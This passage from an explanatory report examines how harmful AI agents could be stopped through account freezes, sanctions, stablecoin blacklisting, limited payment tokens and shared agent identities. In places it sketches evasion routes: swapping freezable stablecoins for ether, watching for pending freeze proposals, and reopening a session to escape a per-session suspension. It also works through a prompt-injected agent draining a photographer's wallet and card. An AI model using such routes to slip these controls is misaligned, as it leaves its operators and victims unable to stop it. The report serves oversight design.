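| 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | Seventh account |

Reporting earlier helps only if investigators trace each transfer faster than the thief makes the next one, because otherwise they fall further behind with every account. Even after only three accounts, a thief who withdrew cash or bought cryptocurrency would escape the investigators in the second and fourth rows. Freezing the cryptocurrency would then depend on whether its issuer can block it.

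Instant payments make *h* much smaller. An ordinary American bank transfer often settles the next business day, which gives banks some time to stop it. An instant payment arrives within seconds at any hour, and the recipient can send it on immediately. EU rules require instant euro transfers to arrive within ten seconds, which leaves no time for staff to investigate a possible match with a sanctions list. The rules therefore require banks to check their customers against EU lists at least once a day instead of checking each instant payment.

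Thieves can also split the money. The FBI reports that someone who takes over a bank account may send 50 or more payments at once to different accounts at several banks. Investigators then have to trace dozens of payments, each a small part of the total. In a joint operation by ten jurisdictions in the first half of 2026, police seized about S$207 million from more than 101,000 frozen accounts, an average of only about S$2,000 per account.

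Banks can share what they know about mule accounts so that investigators don't have to start over each time. A month after the Missouri theft, a city government in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account. The recipient's bank already knew about the account from the earlier freeze and contacted the city's bank, which recalled the payment. Singapore's police have tried sharing information more systematically, by giving selected banks the account numbers and holders' details from scam reports. For every account the police shared, the banks found and disrupted at least one more that nobody had reported.

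### When an agent uses its operator's account

Suppose a known criminal group runs an agent that breaks into companies, and pays for the agent's model and servers from the group's own bank accounts. If the US designated the group under blocking sanctions, banks would have to freeze those accounts and any others they could connect to the group. The sanctions also forbid American companies to supply the group with most goods and services, so any American company providing the model or servers would have to cut the group off too.

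Designating a group under sanctions would probably come too late to stop a particular attack. The agents that broke into Hugging Face needed only four and a half days, and officials are unlikely to identify a group, prepare the case and agree on a listing in that time. The agent could also keep running on services the group had already paid for. Designation is more useful against a group that attacks repeatedly, because it makes each replacement account harder to get. But the group could still use a front company or a bank in a country with weak enforcement.

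A fraud recall is unlikely to help in this case. The group is spending its own money, so no customer complains about the payments. The bank can still close the account under its own terms, but something has to make it suspicious first.

If the operator is honest, a freeze may be unnecessary. The photographer whose agent orders too many prints can ask her bank to block the card. If somebody tricks the agent into paying a false invoice, she can report the payment as fraud, just as she could if she had made the same mistake herself. Freezing the operator's money can also do little to stop the agent. A freeze on OpenAI's bank accounts in July 2026 would have disrupted the company long before it stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

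### When an agent uses a stolen account

If an agent breaks into a dentist's bank account and starts sending money to money mules, the dentist's bank needs to block the login and hold any payments that have not left, while the recipients' banks freeze what has arrived. The banks can do this without knowing whether a person or an agent made the transfers. A sanctions list is the wrong tool here because the account is in the dentist's name, and listing the dentist would punish the victim.

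The FBI's experience suggests that freezing an account can work well for a large transfer reported quickly. It would work less well if an agent sent many small payments on a Saturday night and the victim noticed on Monday. An agent could also watch all the receiving accounts and move the money on as soon as it arrived, without waiting for a human accomplice. Criminals can already automate much of this with ordinary software, so agents may make the problem worse without changing its nature. Agents would still need a supply of mule accounts, and they would lose one with each freeze.

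The agent may also use the dentist's account to pay for its own model access or servers. The bank can stop further card payments and dispute the earlier ones, but the agent keeps what it bought until the seller cancels it. The bank should therefore tell the seller promptly, because the agent would otherwise keep running during a refund dispute that takes weeks.

### Why lists of names don't suit software

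A sanctions list works on people because their identifying details are hard to change. A listed person can use an alias, but has one date of birth and a limited number of passports. Most also have property and business partners that investigators can connect to them.

An agent has no comparable details for a bank to check. Its operator can rename it, switch it to another model or start a new copy within minutes. It can't normally hold a bank account in its own name, so a bank sees its payments under the name of the operator or a theft victim.

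Governments' sanctions lists include some things besides people and companies. The US list includes ships and gives each ship's International Maritime Organization number, which stays the same when the owner changes the ship's name or flag. Software is harder to list. The US designation of the crypto service Tornado Cash led to a court fight over whether the service's code was property. Even if the law allowed an agent to be listed, banks would need a number that the operator couldn't discard and a way to see it in a payment.

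For now, banks can act on an agent more easily through account numbers, as they do in Singapore's trial. Every transfer includes an account number, and a bank can block it before anyone knows who or what is giving the instructions. But the list of blocked numbers needs constant updating, because an entry stops being useful once the operator moves to another account. A person's name, by contrast, can stay on a sanctions list for years and still match new accounts opened under it.

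## Freezing stablecoins and other crypto-assets

The company that issues a stablecoin can block an account without knowing who owns it, whereas a bank applying sanctions law looks for a name. Crypto-tokens are held at addresses on a blockchain, a public record of transactions that many computers keep jointly. Anyone can create an address for free without giving a name, but everyone can see what it holds and where its money goes. An issuer can therefore block stolen stablecoins as soon as somebody points out the address, whether a person or an AI agent controls it.

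### How an issuer blocks an address

The largest stablecoin is Tether's USDT, and its main competitor is Circle's USDC. Both run on smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain. These programs record how many tokens each address holds and carry out transfers.

Tether freezes an address by calling its contract's "addBlackList" function, which blocks the address from sending USDT until Tether removes it from the blacklist. *The Tether Freeze Regime*, an analysis by the blockchain data company Bitquery, reports that the freeze starts with the next block of transactions. Frozen addresses can still receive USDT, and about 29% of them did, taking in $918 million that the recipients could not spend. Circle's contract blocks transfers in both directions, according to AMLBot's *Stablecoin Freezes 2023–2025*, so anyone who tries to pay a frozen address keeps the money.

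Tether can destroy tokens only after freezing the address that holds them. A second function then sets the address's balance to zero. By 12 August 2026 Tether had destroyed $1.43 billion of tokens at 2,434 addresses. Each token is a claim on dollars and other assets that Tether holds in reserve, and Tether keeps those assets when it destroys the token. It can then create the same number of new tokens and send them to the victim or the police, which transfers the value to somebody else, much as a seizure does. Circle has no such procedure, so frozen USDC stays where it is until Circle lifts the freeze.

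Bitcoin and ether are built into their networks and have no issuer. Thousands of independent computers process any transfer signed with the address's secret key. Freezing a thief's bitcoin would require most of those computers to run software that rejects the thief's transfers. A thief who holds USDT can therefore escape a freeze by swapping it for ether. *CeFi vs. DeFi* (2021), a comparison of conventional and blockchain finance, points out that a thief can also deposit USDT in a liquidity pool, a contract that holds many people's tokens for trading. Freezing the thief's address would then achieve nothing, and freezing the pool would trap everyone else's money too.

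### The delay before a freeze takes effect

A single key controls Tether's freezes, as Bitquery writes, but several people must approve each one, as AMLBot writes. The contract accepts freeze commands only from its owner, which is a multi-signature wallet, another contract that acts only when enough of Tether's signers have approved.

The extra approvals keep one dishonest or hacked employee from freezing people's money. They also warn the target, because the proposed freeze appears publicly before the last signer approves it. BlockSec's *USDT Freeze 2026* (2026), a guide by a blockchain security company, reports on all 8,310 freezes that Tether proposed and carried out between November 2017 and February 2026. In 449 of them, the target moved money during the delay, $215.5 million in total. The median time from the proposal to the first escaping transfer was 77 minutes, but the fastest took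 three seconds, which suggests that a program was watching for proposals. In the largest escape, $37.3 million left a Tron address in under four minutes. (Tron is a blockchain with very low fees, where most USDT now moves.)

AMLBot had earlier estimated the losses at about $78 million since 2017. Tether confirmed the delay but defended it as a tradeoff for protecting a system worth over $100 billion from unilateral freezes. It also said it had by then frozen or reissued over $2.7 billion in illicit money.

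Tether has a reasonable case, since even BlockSec's higher figure is under 4% of the $5.85 billion held in addresses when Tether froze them. But Tether's reply overstates the trade-off. Some multi-signature wallets collect approvals privately and publish only the finished order, so Tether could keep the safeguard without giving the warning.

### How much money is left to freeze

Far more money leaves before anyone proposes a freeze. Bitquery collected all 11,085 freezes on Ethereum and Tron from November 2017 to 12 August 2026 and reconstructed what each address held when it was frozen. It then measured how much of the money each address had ever received was already gone.

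| Time from first money received to freeze | Share already gone, Ethereum | Share already gone, Tron |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 days | 41% | 72% |
| 8 to 30 days | 72% | 82% |
| 31 to 180 days | 72% | 95% |
| Over 180 days | 88% | 99% |

Tether catches most of the money on Ethereum only if it acts within the first week, and on Tron it misses most of the money even then. In 2026, only about a fifth of freezes came within a week.

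The counts look reliable. BlockSec counted 9,597 frozen addresses on 26 July 2026, and Bitquery's figures imply 9,742 about two weeks later. Bitquery also checked its reconstructed balances against the amounts Tether published when destroying tokens, and over 99% matched to the cent.

The meaning of the percentages is less certain. Bitquery measures time from when an address first receives money, which could be long before any crime, and the money that left includes ordinary spending. Some of that money also went to addresses that were later frozen. Of the money that left addresses Tether froze quickly, $629 million went to other addresses that Tether froze later, although the owners may have moved it again by then.

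Bitquery warns against quoting the overall totals, in which 81% of the money was gone on Ethereum and 98.5% on Tron. Ten addresses received 29% of the money in the Ethereum data and passed on nearly all of it, but the median frozen Ethereum address had sent nothing out. Bitquery considers the table above safe from this problem, but the table's percentages are also shares of dollars, so a few large addresses could still strongly influence each row.

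### Addresses on the US sanctions list

Bitquery found that Tether had frozen all 80 Ethereum addresses and all 100 Tron addresses sanctioned by the US government. When a government supplies an address, Tether does not need to detect the illicit activity or identify who is behind it.

But the money may be gone by the time an address is frozen. The blog post *Not A Bug But A Feature* (2026) describes a study by Charoenwong and colleagues of crypto addresses that the US put on its sanctions list over several years. For almost every group behind the addresses, nearly all the money had left before the listing, and freezing typically came 10 to 20 days after the theft. The addresses still held about $944 million when they were listed, and their owners then moved $930 million of it, probably in part because many addresses held ether or other assets that no issuer can block. A sanctions listing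 forbids people to deal with an address, but the blockchain keeps processing its transfers.

Freezes have worked best against money that wasn't being moved. In April 2026 Tether froze $344 million at two Tron addresses, which the US linked to Iran's central bank. One had never sent anything, and the other had sent less than $16 million of the $228 million it had received. BlockSec compares this pattern to a government storing reserves.

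Tether has responded more slowly to some other governments. EconoTimes' *Senate Democratic Staff Cite More Than $34.6 Million in USDT Outflows* (2026) reports that Israel published a seizure notice in June 2023 for 39 wallet addresses linked to a man named Tawfiq al-Law. Of these, 34 stayed unfrozen until March 2024, and more than $34.6 million left the wallets after the notice. Tether's chief executive, Paolo Ardoino, defended the company's broader record in response.

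### Freezes that Tether later lifted

Tether had released 1,303 of the 11,045 addresses by August 2026, or 12%. Many owners waited a long time.

| | Ethereum | Tron |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses released | 345 | 958 |
| Value when frozen | $451 million | $300 million |
| Median wait | 386 days | 49 days |
| Released within 30 days | 19% | 23% |

BlockSec reports a median wait of 18.2 days before release and a release rate of 3.6%, but it counted only addresses that Tether both froze and released during 2025. It therefore could not have recorded a wait as long as 386 days. The law firm EMM Legal's guide, *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, repeats the 3.6% as the share of addresses "ever" released, which is too low.

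Bitquery concludes that Tether had frozen the released addresses by mistake. Its main evidence is that companies that label blockchain addresses had linked only four of the 1,303 to anything illicit. But those companies had flagged only about 5% of the addresses that are still frozen, which weakens this evidence. AMLBot also connects some large releases in late 2024 to the return of money to victims. Many releases were probably corrections, but nobody outside Tether can say how many, because Tether doesn't publish its reason for each freeze. Bitquery also found no published way to appeal a freeze.

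A freeze can affect people who did nothing wrong. *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* (Daodu, 2026) warns that an issuer may block someone who unknowingly accepted stolen tokens in a private trade. The owner then has to persuade Tether to reconsider. This is especially hard for small holders, and 18% of the frozen Tron addresses that held any money had less than $1,000.

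Owners of larger sums can sue. In April 2025 Tether froze about $44.7 million at the request of Bulgarian police. Riverstone Consultancy, a Texas firm, sued to make Tether release the money or pay damages. It argued that the police had bypassed the formal procedure for international requests and that the freeze had caused it to miss investment opportunities.

### When an issuer has to act

Tether's terms allow it to freeze tokens whenever it considers this "prudent", and it sometimes acts before any court does. Circle's policy permits a freeze only to protect the network's security or to comply with the law. By Bitquery's count, Circle has frozen 808 Ethereum addresses, about a quarter as many as Tether, and reversed 28% of those freezes, compared with Tether's 11%. Circle lifts a freeze when the legal order behind it ends, so the reversal rates don't show which company makes more mistakes.

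Waiting for legal grounds can let thieves get away. In April 2026, critics faulted Circle for not freezing money stolen from Drift, a crypto platform unrelated to the sales chatbot of the same name (Kubinec, 2026, *Tether extends $127.5 million in funding to crypto platform Drift*).

US law is making some freezes compulsory. The GENIUS Act, signed in July 2025, takes effect by 18 January 2027 at the latest. Its licensing rules require stablecoin issuers to be technically able to freeze, seize or destroy tokens, and to do so when they receive a lawful order. The order must come from a court or an authorised federal agency, identify the tokens or accounts with reasonable particularity, and be open to review or appeal under the law. Trading platforms may offer stablecoins from foreign issuers such as Tether in the US only if those issuers can and do obey these orders. BlockSec describes freezing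 as moving from the issuer's discretion to a condition of its licence.

Issuers must also have procedures for blocking transactions that break federal or state law. These requirements don't guarantee a fast response to a theft, because an agency needs time to trace the money and write the order. If the thief swaps the tokens for ether in the meantime, the issuer can no longer freeze the stolen funds. The fastest freezes will still depend on issuers being willing to act on a phone call, without waiting for an order.

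### The Bybit and Binance thefts

How much stolen crypto can be frozen depends heavily on which asset the thief takes. Being able to trace ether, for example, doesn't give anyone the power to stop it. In February 2025 hackers stole about $1.46 billion from the crypto exchange Bybit, almost all of it in ether and closely related tokens. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. A unit run by Tether, Tron and the analytics company TRM Labs froze about $9 million, or 0.6% of the total. Two months after the theft, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that 68.6% of the money could still be traced, 27.6% had become untraceable and 3.8% had been frozen.

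The theft from Binance on 29 October 2026 was more than four times as large. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance* (2026) attributes it to the same North Korean group. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) reports that the attackers took most of the money in about 20 minutes. Tether froze $971 million 37 minutes after the main theft, and Circle froze $823 million three minutes later. Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026) reports that, after more freezes, the analytics company Elliptic put the total frozen at about 44% of the stolen money, compared with a recovery rate of about 3% for Bybit.

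The difference between 3% and 44% comes mainly from the kinds of assets stolen. The Binance attackers took a lot of stablecoins and still had almost $1.8 billion of them when the issuers acted. Nobody froze the 18,270 bitcoin or the ether on Ethereum's main network. Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) reports that more than three weeks later, $2.35 billion remained in wallets linked to the attackers. The attackers had also sent $149 million in bitcoin through coinjoins, transactions that combine many people's payments to hide who paid whom.

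A freeze also doesn't return the money by itself. Law360's *FBI Seizes $1.2B In Crypto Tied To Binance Heist* reports that the FBI seized more than $1.2 billion of the stolen crypto in November. Binance had replaced the stolen assets from its own resources but had not said how much it had received back.

Elliptic found no evidence that AI agents made decisions in the theft, according to Radar Digital's *Binance* (2026). An agent wouldn't have needed much skill to avoid the freezes better than the thieves did. It could have started swapping the stablecoins for ether as soon as it had them, although selling that much so quickly would have lowered the price it got.

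### When a network's governors move the money

Ether is easier to interfere with on some networks than on others. Arbitrum is a layer-2 network, which processes transactions more cheaply than Ethereum and then records the results on Ethereum. Its 12-member Security Council can change the network's software in an emergency if nine members sign.

After the Binance theft, the council temporarily replaced the software that relays transactions into Arbitrum. The replacement let the council issue two transactions as if they had come from the thieves' address, without the secret key. These moved 8,425 ether and 74.6 million of Arbitrum's own tokens to a holding address. This was closer to a seizure than to the freeze described in news reports, because the council took the assets out of the thieves' control. It did not need a court order. The assets were worth about $30 million, or 0.5% of the theft.

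The council had done this once before. In April 2026 thieves took about $292 million from KelpDAO, a blockchain finance service. ethereum.miami's *Arbitrum Freezes $71M as KelpDAO Exploit Fallout Spreads* reports that Arbitrum's council secured $71 million of it, or 24%, but the council could not freeze the rest. Bloomberg's *Hackers Behind $300 Million Crypto Theft Now Laundering Loot* (2026) reports that laundering picked up shortly after the council acted, as about $175 million moved to two new wallets and then through services that hide where money came from. The timing suggests that losing part of the money may have prompted the thieves to launder the rest faster.

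Many other networks could probably intervene in a similar way. According to the tracking site L2BEAT, cited by Basis Desk, 79 of 83 layer-2 networks can change their software without giving users time to withdraw first. Governors can also halt transactions for all users at once. During a theft from the trading service Balancer in November 2025, the board of a bridge (a service that moves tokens between blockchains) temporarily halted withdrawals of several major tokens. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) contrasts this with emergency bodies whose powers are deliberately narrow so that a mistake affects fewer people. A halt is useful when nobody yet knows which addresses belong to the thief, but it also makes every honest user wait.

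### Tornado Cash and code that nobody owns

The US government tested how far sanctions could reach into a blockchain when it sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022. Tornado Cash is a mixer, a set of smart contracts that hides where crypto came from. Users deposit a standard amount, such as one ether, into a shared pool. Later they withdraw the same amount to a new address by proving cryptographically that they made a deposit, without revealing which one. The Treasury alleged that people had laundered more than $7 billion through it since 2019, including over $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers.

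The designation covered the addresses of the contracts themselves, so Americans could no longer legally use them, even for privacy. Circle froze USDC at the listed addresses, while Tether said two weeks later that it had received no specific request and was waiting for instructions from law enforcement, according to BlockSec. The project's website and code repository went offline. Some companies that assemble Ethereum's blocks refused to include Tornado Cash transactions, which had to wait for another company to accept them.

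Use of the mixer fell sharply but didn't stop. The developers had permanently given up their power to change the main contracts in 2020, so nobody could shut the contracts down. Anyone who could send a transaction to Ethereum could still make a deposit or withdrawal, including thieves who ignored US law.

Six users of the crypto mixer Tornado Cash sued the Treasury for putting it on the sanctions list. The sanctions statute allows the government to block "property" in which a foreign person has an interest, so the case depended on whether the mixer's smart contracts were property. A federal court in Texas sided with the Treasury in 2023, but the Fifth Circuit appeals court reversed that decision in November 2024. It held that the unchangeable contracts were not property because nobody could own them or exclude anyone else from using them. The ruling did not cover contracts that somebody could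 still control. The court acknowledged the danger of criminals using the mixer but left it to Congress to update the law. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list in March 2025.

The ruling leaves the government free to sanction people and companies that deal with such code. For example, the government could forbid an exchange to accept money from a thief on the sanctions list, no matter how many contracts the money had passed through. An agent that already held ether could have used Tornado Cash throughout the designation, but afterwards it would have had trouble spending the ether at a company that checked where the money had come from.

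## Payment tokens issued to AI agents

Payment companies now offer payment tokens, which are credentials that stand in for a card or account and let an AI agent pay within set limits. A photographer whose agent pays a print lab can cancel the agent's token and keep using the card behind it. Freezing her bank account would also stop the agent's payments, but it would keep her from paying her rent.

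People have started letting agents shop for them. According to Meta figures cited in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026), 10 million people in the US downloaded the company's Muse agent in 40 days. Shopping was its most common use, and purchases averaged over $200. *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that 56% of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise payments.

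### Signed mandates in Google's protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025. It relies on mandates, which are signed statements of what a user allows an agent to buy. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the shop. A payment mandate covers the money and goes to the credential provider (the company, such as a digital wallet provider, that supplies the payment details) and the companies that process the payment.

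If the user is present, she simply approves the finished basket. If she wants the agent to buy something later without her, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out a longer procedure:

1. The agent drafts the limits, such as which shops it may use and how much it may spend.
2. A trusted screen, which must not rely on an AI model, shows her the limits. She approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and this creates signed "open" mandates that only her agent's key can use.
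3. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs "closed" mandates for that exact basket and price.
4. The credential provider checks the payment against her limits and releases a payment token for it.
5. The shop checks the basket, and its payment processor checks the payment.

The limits can cover the payee, the amount, the dates, the number of repeat purchases and the total budget. One sample in the documentation lets an agent spend up to $200 on one pair of shoes at one shop within an hour.

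AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads contains instructions that hijack it. The protocol therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker and relies on the limits to cap the loss. This should work well for an honest user whose agent has been tricked, but much less well against a malicious operator, who can sign a mandate with high limits.

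Withdrawing a mandate is harder than limiting one. The verification rules in AP2's *Agent Authorization* cover signatures and limits, but not whether the user has since revoked the mandate. AP2 recommends that the shopping agent give users a way to manage their mandates, but users may not be able to rely on this if that agent is the one causing harm. The credential provider is better placed to stop the agent, because the agent needs a new payment token for each purchase and the provider can refuse to issue one.

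### Card tokens, Stripe tokens and stablecoin payments

Visa Intelligent Commerce links a card token to a purchase instruction that the customer has approved. According to Bank of America, the instruction's fields include an end time and a threshold for declining payments. The agent's developer has to register with Visa, which checks the agent's signature whenever the agent fetches card details. This check can't stop an agent that has already fetched the details, but the bank that issued the card can still decline the payment when the shop charges the card.

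A developer can also ask Visa to cancel an instruction, but the request must include details of how and when the customer's identity was verified. This requirement is easier to meet when a customer has changed her mind than when an investigator is acting without her. In an emergency, the card issuer can suspend the token itself, as it can with tokens in phone wallets.

Mastercard also registers agents before they can pay. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* describes an additional proof of the customer's intent that is sent with each payment and should make disputes easier to settle. Stripe, a payment processor, obtains agent tokens from both networks. American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce* quotes a Stripe manager saying that agents can use a token at any seller that accepts agent payments.

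Stripe's own shared payment tokens are much narrower. Each works for one seller, up to a maximum amount and until an expiry time, according to Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*. The agent can revoke the token at any time, and Stripe then refuses further charges and notifies the seller. Stripe's *Orchestrated Commerce Agreements API* (2026) says either the agent or the seller can end the agreement between them, which also withdraws access.

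The agent's side sets the limits on a shared payment token and can issue more tokens. The limits protect the buyer from a seller who overcharges, but they restrain a harmful agent only if someone else controls the Stripe account that issues the tokens.

x402 is a protocol for paying for things online, often in stablecoins. When an agent requests a paid service, the server replies with the web's "payment required" code, 402, along with the price and the address to pay. The agent signs a payment, and a company called a facilitator checks it and settles it on a blockchain. Under x402's *Exact Scheme*, the signature fixes the amount and the recipient, so the facilitator can't redirect the money. Fireblocks, which provides crypto infrastructure, also describes a scheme in which the agent signs a maximum and the facilitator settles the final amount.

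A signed x402 payment can go through after the agent has lost its wallet key. FluxaPay makes signatures valid for 60 seconds by default, but Circle requires at least three days so that it can settle payments in batches. A facilitator rejects a payment that the payer's balance can't cover, so an operator who still has the key to an ordinary wallet can block unsettled payments by moving the money out.

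A completed card payment is much easier to undo than a blockchain transfer. The shop can refund a card payment, or the customer can dispute it through her bank, but blockchain transfers have no equivalent. *x402-lifecycle-fsm* (2026), a proposed extension, points out that the basic protocol doesn't define what happens to a payment before or after the exchange of messages, including any reversal.

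| Scheme | What the permission is limited to | Who can stop it | Where the stop takes effect | Undoing a payment | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 mandate | One agent's key, plus any limits on shop, amount, dates and budget | Credential provider | When the agent asks for a payment token | Depends on the payment method; the mandates serve as evidence | Version 0.2; standards work has moved to the FIDO Alliance |
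| Visa agent token | A registered agent and an approved instruction with a threshold and end time | Customer, Visa or card issuer | When the agent fetches card details or the shop charges the card | Refund or dispute | Visa announced live payments in July; parts began as pilots |
| Mastercard agent token | A registered agent and the customer's intent | Mastercard or card issuer | When the shop charges the card | Refund or dispute | Stripe issues them to agents |
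| Stripe shared payment token | One seller, a maximum amount and an expiry time | Agent's side or seller | At Stripe, when the seller tries to charge | Refund or dispute | Stripe's guide labels it a private preview |
| x402 payment | One wallet, recipient, amount and time window | Holder of the wallet key, or the stablecoin's issuer by freezing the address | At the facilitator or on the blockchain | Only if the recipient returns the money | Version 2; Circle and Fireblocks support it |

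### How much a harmful agent could spend

Suppose the photographer's agent reads an email containing hidden instructions and starts spending her money for a thief. It has three ways to pay:

- a card token that works at any shop, with a $500 daily cap that resets at midnight
- a token that works only at the print lab, with $300 left on it
- a wallet holding $2,000 in stablecoins.

She gets an alert at 23:40 on Friday. Assume that the agent has spent nothing on the card token that day, that it can't issue itself new tokens or refill the wallet, and that every payment within the limits goes through. Counting Friday and the day of the cut-off as full days:

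*most it can spend = daily cap × calendar days + amount left on the lab token + wallet balance*

| When she cuts off all three | Card token | Lab token | Wallet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 23:50 | $500 | $300 | $2,000 | $2,800 |
| Saturday 00:10 | $1,000 | $300 | $2,000 | $3,300 |
| Monday 09:00 | $2,000 | $300 | $2,000 | $4,300 |

If she acts within ten minutes instead of waiting until Monday, she saves at most $1,500. All of that is on the card token, because the agent could empty the wallet seconds after the alert.

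Lower limits would save her more. If the card token allowed $100 a day and she kept only $100 in the wallet, the agent could spend at most $800 by Monday morning, less than a third of what it could spend in ten minutes under the original limits.

If she can only cut off one at a time, she should start with the wallet, because it holds the most money and its payments are the hardest to reverse. The lab token can wait, because a thief has little use for other people's wedding prints and the lab may be able to cancel the order.

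### Choosing limits and switches

Spending caps and restrictions on where a token works protect the photographer before anyone notices a problem. They should fit the task as closely as possible. Her agent buys prints on Mondays, so a card token that worked only on Mondays would have blocked all the card spending on Friday night and over the weekend. A cap on any 24-hour period would also be better than one that resets at midnight, because it would have kept card spending to $500 by 00:10 on Saturday.

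Expiry times help for the same reason they help with access tokens, and AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish its task. To stop a payment before the permission expires, somebody has to check online whether the permission is still valid when the agent tries to pay. Card issuers usually have to approve each payment anyway, so they can add this check more easily than a system built around signed permissions can.

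Enforcing a budget also requires an up-to-date total of spending. AP2 requires whoever checks a budget to add up the earlier payments under the mandate. Companies that accept the same mandate would have to share that total, just as they would have to share a count of calls for tokens limited to a number of calls.

EMVCo, the card networks' standards body, has proposed shared "Intent Services" that could help with both problems. Companies involved in a payment could look up what the customer had authorised and update the record as it changed. Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question* reports that EMVCo released the draft on 1 September 2026 and that it imposes no new requirements on merchants selling subscriptions. If companies adopt the idea and check the record before each payment, a withdrawn permission could take effect at all of them.

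The photographer would still have to deal with her card issuer, the print lab's token and her wallet separately, because no scheme in the table can stop payments under all the others. A single switch to stop all her agent's payments would need a list of the agent's tokens and wallets, and a name for the agent that every company recognises. EMVCo may later work on identifying agents, and agent registries could supply the names. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, describes the question of who is behind an agent's transaction as unresolved.

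The switch should suspend long-lived tokens before anyone deletes them, so that recovering from a false alarm doesn't require enrolling the card again. Deleting a single-purchase token matters less, because the agent can request another.

### Declined purchases and dependence on a few companies

Low caps also block purchases that the user wants. Muse purchases average over $200, so a $100 cap would probably stop many of them, or make users approve so many by hand that they raised the cap. Automatic checks that wrongly suspended one user in 1,000 each month would also cut off 10,000 people a month on a service with 10 million users.

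Merchants may turn away legitimate agents as well as harmful ones. Mastercard acknowledges that merchants struggle to tell legitimate agents from malicious bots. Registration should help, but a merchant that accepts only registered agents will still refuse legitimate agents that aren't registered.

Registration and online checks also make agents depend on a few companies, which creates the same outage risk as looking up access tokens. Under one of Visa's arrangements, a single intermediary connects several developers' agents using its own identifier, so blocking that identifier to stop one agent could cut off all of them. A developer who loses access by mistake may not be able to return quickly by registering again, since connecting to Visa's test system alone takes about ten business days.

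The Bank of England staff blog post proposed that financial authorities govern agents through the agents' access to payments. Authorities could then send orders to card networks and credential providers, but they could do much less about an x402 wallet unless the stablecoin's issuer cooperated.

Existing consumer rules may also affect who pays when a cut-off is slow. Under Regulation E, the US rule on electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts, a customer who gives someone her debit card is generally responsible for what that person spends until she tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. The rule was written with people in mind, and it is unclear how a court would apply it to an AI agent. If it does apply, a customer has reason to tell her bank as soon as she withdraws an agent's permission, because her responsibility would generally end then, even if the bank takes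 hours to suspend the token.

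## Suspending an agent's identity

It could help the photographer stop more than her agent's payments if every company recognised the agent by the same name and checked a shared record of whether it was in good standing. A single change to that record could then stop the agent at all of them. Companies can already do something like this within their own systems, but the identifiers and registry needed to do it across the internet are not in general use yet.

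### What an agent identity is

An agent identity combines an identifier for one agent with a way for services to verify that a request comes from that agent. It can work at many services, unlike a login, and it identifies one customer's agent, which the model's name does not. It is also separate from the operator's identity. Suspending the photographer's own identity would lock her out of her accounts and stop every agent she runs.

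An agent's identity can be linked to its operator's without making the operator's name public. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares the link to a licence plate, which connects a car to a driver through a registry. A trusted intermediary could hold the operator's name and release it when, for example, a legal case requires it.

Having an identity also doesn't give an agent permission to act. Surapani and colleagues point out that a service may know exactly which agent sent a request and still have to decide whether to allow it.

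### From a research proposal to working systems

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed giving an ID to each "instance" of an AI system, which is roughly one user's chat session. The ID would contain an identifier and information such as past incidents and links to any agents the instance had created. In one of their scenarios, an agent that makes shopping recommendations malfunctions and starts spamming discussion forums. A forum can revoke the agent's API token, but the agent can move on to new services. If the agent has an ID, all the forums can report the same agent to the company running it, which can shut it down.

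If each identifier covers only one session, a user can get around a suspension by opening a new chat, which gets a new identifier, and pasting in the old conversation. A lasting suspension has to apply to something harder to replace, such as a registration tied to the operator.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, built such a registration out of existing login standards. In the photographer's case it would work like this:

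1. She logs in to an identity provider, which gives her an ID token.
2. She registers her agent there, and the agent gets an ID token of its own.
3. She signs a delegation token that refers to both ID tokens and sets out what the agent may do.
4. The print lab checks the tokens before it accepts an order.

The delegation token can include an expiry time or an address where services can check whether the user has revoked it. Because the agent has its own identity, the user can cut off the agent without logging out.

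Guidance on agents now commonly includes the principle that agents should have traceable identities, so that services can verify an agent, investigators can attribute its actions and somebody can intervene if it causes harm. One proposal for websites, Web Bot Auth, has agents sign their web requests cryptographically. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its requests. But South, in the paper for the OpenID Foundation, explains that Web Bot Auth identifies the platform that runs the agent. A website that blocked a platform's signature because of one bad agent would therefore block every other agent on that platform.

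Another approach uses verifiable credentials, which are signed digital statements that an agent can present to any service. The service can check the signature without relying on a central identity provider. *OpenAgenet* (Xu, 2026) combines such credentials with a shared registry of agents and tools.

| Scheme | What it identifies | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE | A running program | In production at some companies |
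| Microsoft Entra Agent ID and similar products | An agent in a company's systems | Vendors are rolling them out, with limited compatibility |
| Web Bot Auth | The platform behind a web request | IETF proposal with some early adopters |
| Agent Cards, part of Google's A2A protocol | An agent, as its publisher describes it | Published, but no third party vouches for the description |
| Verifiable credentials for agents | An agent and facts about it | One company, Indicio, issues them; an identifier scheme designed for agents is still a draft |
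| Agent extension to SCIM, a standard for managing accounts | An agent's record across a company's services | Experimental draft |
| OpenAgenet | An agent or tool in a shared registry | Reference architecture, not a finished standard |

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on agent identity in February 2026. Otsuka and colleagues found that the paper identified the main problems but gave no guidance on implementing solutions. They also cite a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having their own identities.

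### How suspension would work

The four states that Surapani and colleagues recommend could work as follows.

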